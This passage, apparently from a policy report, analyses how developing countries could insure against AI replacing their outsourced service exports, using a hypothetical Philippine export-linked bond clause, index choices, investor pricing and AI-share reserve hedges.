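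The IMF made the projection in July 2025. Gold and coffee exports then surged, and total goods exports reached about twice what the IMF had expected a year earlier, according to *Relief for Ethiopian debt relief?* (Kessler and Vessereau, 2026). This made the relief for weak exports almost worthless and the bonus for strong ones almost certain, so the governments that had already given Ethiopia debt relief rejected the deal as too generous to bondholders. The agreement that replaced it in June 2026 gives investors the right to buy a future Ethiopian bond at a fixed spread, which becomes valuable if lenders come to trust Ethiopia more. Kessler and Vessereau like this design because a government cannot easily manipulate a market price. But the agreement has no export trigger, so it would not lower Ethiopia's payments if exports collapsed.

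### A clause for service exports

In a hypothetical example, the Philippines sells a ten-year, $10 billion bond that pays 5.5 percent interest, or $550 million a year.

- **Index:** exposed service exports, averaged over the three latest years with published data.
- **Baseline:** $33.5 billion in the year of the sale, growing by 3 percent a year. The contract fixes this path in advance.
- **Threshold:** 90 percent of the baseline, averaged over the same three years.
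- **Relief:** the government pays 1 percent less interest for each percentage point by which the index is below the threshold. The same rule applies to the principal at the end.
- **Cap:** no payment falls by more than 30 percent.

Suppose exports fall by 25 percent over five years and then stay at that level. The interest payment in year 5 depends on exports in years 2 to 4, which average $28.5 billion, compared with a baseline average of $36.6 billion. The index is then 77.8 percent of the baseline, 12.2 points below the threshold, so the government pays $483 million instead of $550 million.

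| Path of exports | Cut in interest, year 5 | Cut in principal, year 10 | Total saved over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 5% a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter lost for one year, then full recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth stops | 0 | 11% | $1.3 billion |
| 25% fall | 12% | 30% | $3.8 billion |
| 60% fall | 30% | 30% | $4.1 billion |

The three-year average filters out a short slump, which the country can borrow to get through, but captures a slow decline that a one-year trigger would miss. Because the baseline rises, the clause also pays if exports merely stop growing. The cut in principal matters most because it reduces the debt instead of postponing it. The sliding scale avoids the sharp steps in the Ethiopian deal, under which a one-dollar difference in exports at the $14.25 billion threshold would have changed the last payment by $50 million.

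One bond would offset little of the country's net loss, which is $8.1 billion a year in the 25 percent case. If all the government's foreign-currency debt of about $92 billion carried the clause, payments of roughly $18 billion a year would fall by up to $5.5 billion. That would take many years, because the government could add the clause only as old debts came due. Development banks hold part of the debt and seldom forgive principal.

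### Which index to use

The clause could use the country's own receipts, all the relevant services that rich countries import, or the price of outsourced work.

| | Own receipts | Rich countries' total imports | Price of outsourced work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis risk | Lowest, but AI fees passed on to foreign suppliers inflate it | High, because one exporter can lose while the total grows | High, because it misses cancelled contracts |
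| Manipulation | Possible, because the borrower publishes the figures | Very hard for any borrower | Possible, because firms would report their own prices |
| Publication delay | Two to six months | About five weeks for broad American totals, longer for detail | Unknown, because someone would have to build it |
| Moral hazard | Small | Almost none | Small |

Export receipts come closest to measuring the loss that matters, but they can understate it because they include the fees that an exporter, such as a Manila call centre, pays to a foreign software maker. Ideally the contract would subtract these fees, but no country publishes them.

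A total for rich countries can move in the opposite direction from one exporter's sales. In 2025–26, for example, American purchases of Indian software grew while India's exports of outsourced office work stalled. An index dominated by software would have risen even if call centres had been closing. A price index misses cancelled contracts. It can also fall while income rises, as it would have done for the Pune contractor when demand was strong. The clause would then have given India relief even though its income had risen.

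Moral hazard is the risk that protection makes a government less careful. In year 10 of the hypothetical bond, the Philippines would have to lose about $1.3 billion of exports over three years to save $105 million, so it would have no reason to neglect the industry. Changing the reported figures would cost much less. The central bank's and the industry association's estimates of outsourcing revenue already differ by $6.5 billion, so a change of definition could be enough to trigger the clause.

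The best compromise may be to use the country's own figures for export receipts and check them against its customers' government statistics. The levels would not match. For 2003, India reported selling about $8.7 billion of such services to the United States, while American statistics showed only about $0.4 billion bought from unaffiliated suppliers. But the contract could change payments only if both series fell, and could name an outside body to recalculate the baseline whenever statisticians changed a definition.

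### Who would accept the risk

If investors were certain that exports would fall by 25 percent, the clause would lower the bond's present value by about 23 percent, and they would want an extra 3 percentage points of interest a year. If they thought the fall had a one-in-five chance and otherwise expected growth to continue, a fair price for the clause would be about 0.6 points, or $60 million a year. They might also charge for the unfamiliar risk. The premiums that Igan and colleagues found, applied to the 30 percent of payments at risk, would add 1.3 to 3.8 points.

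Over ten years the clause would therefore cost the Philippines between $1.9 billion and $4.4 billion. It would provide $3.8 billion of relief if exports fell by a quarter, and nothing if they kept growing. That makes it expensive insurance even at the lower price, and a bad deal at the upper one. The bond-market association ICMA has published model terms for GDP-linked bonds, and its *Climate Resilient Debt Clauses (CRDCs)* lists them beside ICMA's pause clauses. But nearly all government debt still has fixed terms.

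Investors who gain from AI could charge less for this insurance. If a pension fund with many AI shares insured the Philippines, it would pay out when AI replaced call centres and its shares had probably risen. It would collect premiums when the technology disappointed and its shares had probably fallen, so the insurance would make its total income steadier. American banks that save money by replacing call centres are in a similar position. In 1993, the economist Robert Shiller proposed a general version of this trade, in which investors could buy and sell claims on countries' incomes.

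Investors already insure governments against storms. Jamaica received $150 million from a World Bank catastrophe bond after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Investors had paid when they bought the bond, so Jamaica did not depend on their ability to pay later. They accept such risks partly because hurricanes are largely unrelated to share prices, and because a storm bond usually lasts only a few years. Insurance against losing exports to AI would have to last a decade, and a fund that is optimistic about AI would probably rather buy more AI shares than set aside cash to guarantee a payout.

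### AI shares as a national hedge

Instead of buying insurance, a country could hold shares in AI companies. If AI replaced its call-centre work, gains on the shares would offset part of the lost export income. Some central banks and state funds already hold shares. The Swiss National Bank keeps about a quarter of its foreign currency investments in them, and Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in American technology companies, though neither bought the shares to insure against lost service exports.

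Suppose the Philippine central bank moved 5 percent of its reserves, or $4.9 billion, into AI shares.

| What happens | Result for the shares | Result for the Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces call centres and AI companies earn high profits | Double in value | The $4.9 billion gain covers about seven months of the export loss |
| AI replaces call centres, but competition keeps AI companies' profits low | Halve in value | A $2.5 billion loss comes on top of the export loss |
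| AI disappoints, and investors move into neglected markets | Halve in value | Exports grow and capital arrives, so the loss is affordable |
| AI disappoints, and investors sell emerging-market assets too | Halve in value | Exports grow, but reserves shrink just as capital leaves |

Even when it works, a hedge of AI shares is too small to replace the lost income. To provide $8.1 billion a year by spending 4 percent of its value, a fund would need about $200 billion, twice the country's reserves. Such a fund could at most pay for a transition. The hedge also depends on AI companies keeping the gains from AI. If cheap competing models push prices down, the gains will go to the banks that use the software instead of the fund.

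The events of 2026 support both of the outcomes in which AI disappoints. Foreigners bought Indian shares in July as investors left AI hardware companies, but the IMF has warned that a correction could hurt India too. One month of investors switching between kinds of shares is weak evidence of what they would do in a panic.

If the Philippine central bank held 20 percent of its reserves in AI shares and those shares lost half their value, it would lose $9.8 billion, nearly as much as the country's balance of payments deficit from January to October 2026. A long-term fund separate from the reserves would not have to sell in a crash. The Philippines has had a state investment fund, Maharlika, since 2023, but it was set up mainly to invest at home.

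A country that bought call options on AI shares, which pay out only if the shares rise above an agreed price, could lose no more than the options cost, as with Mexico's oil insurance. But it would have to renew them every few years, and new options bought after a long rise in AI shares would not pay for the gains it had already missed.
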